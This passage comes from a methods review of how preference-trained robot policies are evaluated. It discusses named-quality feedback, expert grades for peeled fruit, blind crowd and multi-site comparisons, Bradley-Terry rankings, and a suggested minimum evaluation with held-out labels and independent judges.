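Torne and colleagues used a baseline with more pairs to test whether the advantage comes simply from having more answers. For the toast task, 295 pairs produced about 1,480 separate answers, so they collected 1,492 overall preferences. These raised success only from 0% to 10%, compared with 70% for named qualities. This is good evidence that asking about separate qualities helped on that task. The evidence for folding shorts is weaker because the 25-point lead over the best baseline is less than twice its standard error.

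The 38-point average lead somewhat overstates the advantage of named qualities because of the cube task. In that task, the robot has to use whichever of three bowls the user chooses, and a policy that receives only an overall score gets no information about that choice. Without this task, named qualities average 73% and the best baseline 40%, which is still a large difference.

Annotators had less freedom to choose qualities than the title suggests. According to the appendix, they wrote their own for the toast task, using 41 different labels, but the other three tasks had fixed lists. Another passage, though, describes annotators inventing new criteria for the shorts as the robot improved. They first judged whether the robot made each fold, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. If criteria do change like this, labels from the first round can't fully test a policy from the last.

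According to the contribution statement, three of the authors ran the real-robot experiments and collected the preferences, so these are probably expert labels. Torne and colleagues don't describe a blind comparison of the finished policies or define exactly what counted as success. The table-setting figures can't be counts of complete successes over 20 attempts, because 94% of 20 isn't a whole number. They may include partial credit. A success rate also can't show whether people outside the project would prefer the neater folds or the more careful placement.

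### Human grades for peeled fruit

*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a person's grade as the main result. One expert annotator rated peels from 0 to 9 for thickness, continuity and smoothness, and a score above 3 counted as a success. The annotator gave scores instead of comparisons, but the evaluation problem is the same.

After training on the annotator's labels, the robot's success rate on apples rose from 60% to 100%, and its average grade rose from 3.8 to 7.1. On potatoes, the average grade rose from 5.9 to 7.3. The apple success rates are weak evidence because each policy had only five trials. If the two policies were equally good, both failures would belong to the earlier policy 22% of the time by chance. The grades are more informative because they separate a barely acceptable peel from a very good one.

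Lin and colleagues also tested the reward model on the 20% of recordings they held out of training, and it ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the annotator. This check is useful and doesn't require a benchmark reward, but it measures agreement with only one person's standard. Someone who prefers thick, quick peels might disagree with both the annotator and the model.

### Judges who didn't train the policy

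Several recent evaluations of finished robot policies offer better models for a blind test. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran pairs of policies on real robot arms without knowing which policies they were running. Each evaluator chose a task, ran both policies from closely matched starting positions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why. Collecting both the score and the preference is useful because two robots can finish the same task while one does it much more smoothly. The ranking of seven policies from 612 such comparisons was more accurate than the ranking from conventional testing at one site, judged against tests of every policy on every task.

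Videos make this cheaper. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, collected more than 8,500 preferences from crowd workers, who watched two policies attempt the same simulated task. They found that requiring a written reason made the answers more accurate. To rank the policies, they used the Bradley-Terry model again, but with one strength $\theta$ for each policy:

$$P(\text{policy A beats policy B}) = \frac{\theta_A}{\theta_A + \theta_B}$$

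A policy twice as strong as another should win two thirds of their comparisons. Jangir and colleagues left ties out of this calculation. A small study should also report ties, because without them 20 wins, 10 losses and 70 ties would look about the same as 67 wins and 33 losses.

The number of different situations the judges see also matters. *EZCAM* (2026), which trains a robot to take photographs, reports 1,590 blind judgements from 106 people, with left and right positions randomised. The robot's photograph won easily in all 15 pairs. These judgements are very strong evidence about those 15 pairs, but for predicting results in a new scene, the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 1,590.

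### A minimum evaluation for a new study

A new study with human labels should report at least three things alongside the benchmark score.

1. **Task success.** Researchers should define it before training and keep it separate from style. For a walker, it could be the share of episodes without a fall, together with the distance covered. Twenty attempts are too few for small differences: with 14 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%.

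2. **Accuracy on held-out human labels.** The test clips should come from recordings that the reward model hasn't seen. Researchers should also measure how often two people agree, since that limits the accuracy anyone can expect. If two people agree on 80% of pairs and all pairs are equally hard, even a model that always gives the more common answer will match an individual only 89% of the time. Some test pairs should show the finished policy, because a reward model can be accurate on old recordings and still overrate new behaviour.

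3. **Blind comparison by new people.** The judges shouldn't have labelled the training data or worked on the method. They should compare the policy with one trained on scripted labels for the same queries, and with the oracle. Both policies in a pair should start from the same state, in random left-right order, with the reward hidden. With 100 different pairs and no ties, a policy needs 61 wins to rule out chance at the 5% level.

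If the judges receive the original labelling rules, the comparison tests whether the policy follows those rules. If they receive only a description of the task, it also tests whether the rules captured what people want. Giving each set of instructions to half the judges would help to show whether a poor result comes from the policy or from the rules.

Together, the results can explain a benchmark score that would be ambiguous alone. The comparison here is with the policy trained on scripted labels.

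| Accuracy on held-out labels | Blind comparison | Benchmark score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | wins | lower | people value something that the reward leaves out |
| High | loses | lower | the reward model overrates new behaviour, or the algorithm handles its scores badly |
| Near 50% | about even | similar | the data and the algorithm did most of the work |

This takes little human time. At ten seconds per judgement, three people could each judge 100 pairs in under 17 minutes, whereas collecting 2,000 training labels at the same pace would take more than five hours.
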